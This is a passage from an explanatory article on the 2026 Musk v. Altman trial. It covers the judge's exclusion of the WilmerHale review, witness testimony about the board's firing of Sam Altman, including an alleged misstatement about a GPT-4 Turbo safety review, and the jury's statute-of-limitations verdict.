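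In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (25 March 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted the motion only in part, but Musk got most of what he wanted. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, but OpenAI's witnesses could not say that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied.

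An organization's reliance on legal advice is "neither surprising nor controversial", she wrote, so the jury could hear that OpenAI had relied on it. But OpenAI could not strengthen its case by describing the scope or nature of the investigation, because that would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Musk's lawyers would presumably have asked what instructions the committee gave, whom the investigators interviewed and what those people said. OpenAI could have claimed privilege over many of the answers.

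Musk had also raised hearsay and privilege. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts often exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. On privilege, Musk argued that OpenAI had released some of its lawyers' findings while keeping the rest confidential. Gonzalez Rogers noted both arguments but did not rule on either. Elsewhere in the order she excluded press releases about the California and Delaware attorneys general as hearsay, so she might well have excluded OpenAI's press release on the review on that ground too.

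She saw no basis for admitting any of the five exhibits attached to Musk's motion: resolutions for adoption, the press release on the results, two sets of emails about media coverage, and a social media post by Murati. She did not describe any of them as a WilmerHale report. That fits Farrow's account that the firm delivered its findings orally, although a written report could exist that Musk's lawyers did not have.

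Gonzalez Rogers decided that OpenAI could not benefit from the review's reputation in a trial with no time to test it. She did not find that the investigation was biased or badly done. *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) roughly describes the practical result. The ruling prevented cross-examination about the lawyers' instructions and methods, which would have been the best outside check on the review so far.

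In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers allowed testimony in which Toner answered questions about the Economist article she and McCauley had written. Jurors could therefore hear from directors who stood by the firing, but could not hear that an outside law firm had criticized how they carried it out.

### What the jury heard from Taylor and Altman

Taylor was well placed to testify about the review because he had helped hire the firm and had received its findings. He testified on 11 May as OpenAI's first witness and returned the next day. Lopatto's (2026) live trial coverage for The Verge reported his testimony on OpenAI's finances, its deal with Reddit and a takeover bid from Musk's side. DW also reported what he said about the bid. Neither account mentions the review.

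These accounts are not transcripts, and Taylor may have mentioned in passing that OpenAI consulted lawyers. He had good reason not to say more. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required both sides to warn their witnesses about the judge's rulings, and a witness who violated them could have his entire testimony excluded.

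Altman refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and instead attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (Local News Matters, 2026). WilmerHale's published findings also describe a breakdown in trust, but they don't call it a miscommunication, an explanation that is much kinder to Altman.

Altman also testified that he would return only if the old board were replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Taylor and Summers joined the board under that settlement, so his testimony adds to the doubts about how independent of him they were.

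### Was the process rushed?

The sworn testimony most clearly supports WilmerHale's finding that the Prior Board acted on a shortened timetable and without a full inquiry. At his deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said the process "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

Sutskever also explained how he compiled his memo. He had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Murati supplied most or all of them. Sutskever thought firing Altman was the right response. He didn't send Altman the memo, expecting that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

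OpenAI's lawyer then asked Sutskever which of the people named in the memo he had spoken to. He had not talked to Jason Kwon, whom the memo described as OpenAI's general counsel, or to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. The memo also alleged that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never checked it with Lightcap. When asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

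He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but did not know whether anyone had. He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him, but had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". However, he did not withdraw the allegations, and he answered no when the lawyer asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view.

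OpenAI's lawyer was trying to make the board look careless, and Sutskever could speak only about his own checks. The directors also had other evidence. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that they relied on his report only "in part", and Toner has said that two executives brought them complaints and documentation. Sutskever's account is still damaging, because it shows that the main written case against Altman relied heavily on one colleague and that Sutskever had not tested it.

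The board could have decided quickly even if Sutskever had long had doubts about Altman. He testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, RTÉ reported, which seems hard to reconcile with a rushed process. But at his deposition he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not planned it because it wasn't feasible until enough directors had left that the majority was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

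WilmerHale could also use the memo as a list of people to question. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, enough to cover everyone Sutskever named. If it interviewed them, the Special Committee learned far more about the allegations than the Prior Board had known when it fired Altman.

### Did the directors expect the turmoil?

Sutskever's testimony is also consistent with the finding that the directors did not expect the firing to destabilize OpenAI. The lawyer asked him about a newspaper report that he had expected employees to cheer. He said no, but that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He worked alongside the staff, while he remembered seeing McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings and did not think Toner attended all of those in person. He can't speak for the other three directors, but they were unlikely to foresee the revolt if he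 did not.

At the trial he said he had voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the instability would destroy the company. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, meaning a desperate last attempt.

Sutskever's deposition also covers the days after the firing, which OpenAI's published summary leaves out. He recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner answering, in effect, that this would be consistent with the mission. If his memory is right, at least one director was prepared to accept far more damage than the executives were. The board also briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. Neither episode contradicts WilmerHale's finding, which is about what the directors expected before the firing.

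McCauley pointed to another possible cause of the turmoil. She testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This account is secondhand, but if it is true, the two men helped stir up the revolt.

### Can a complaint about honesty also be about safety?

WilmerHale found that the firing did not stem from concerns about product safety or security. The former directors' testimony is broadly consistent with that finding. They said they removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

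However, one of the memo's examples of dishonesty was about a safety procedure. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed models before release. Under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting Kwon's view to Murati in a dispute about the model GPT-4 Turbo.

Murati described what appears to be the same episode in her recorded deposition, which the jury saw on 6 May. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati said Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

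A false statement of this kind can weaken safety oversight even if the model is harmless. An executive who believes that the lawyers have waived a review has no reason to submit the model for one. The directors may never find out, because they depend on the chief executive to tell them. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, was asked at the trial to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. He said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

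The evidence for that hypothetical is incomplete. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. Murati is a better witness because she heard Altman's statement herself, but whether it was false depends on what the legal team had told him, which Kwon would know more about. Her own position is also complicated, because she supplied the memo's screenshots, then pushed for Altman's return, and now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

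Other testimony links honesty to oversight more broadly. Toner repeated under oath her complaint about ChatGPT's launch and presented it as part of a pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever had also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

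None of this testimony contradicts WilmerHale's finding about the directors' motives, but that finding doesn't mean safety had nothing to do with their distrust.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours, finding that Musk had brought his claims too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. A claim filed after the statute of limitations has run out fails whether or not it has merit. The jury's role was advisory, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), so the final decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. Six months later the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) still described the case as a loss for Musk and did not mention an appeal.

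The jury did not decide whether the Prior Board was right to fire Altman or whether WilmerHale investigated him properly. Musk's lawyers used the firing mainly to attack Altman's credibility. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, put it to Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman disagreed and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury did not have to decide whom to believe, because Musk had sued too late.
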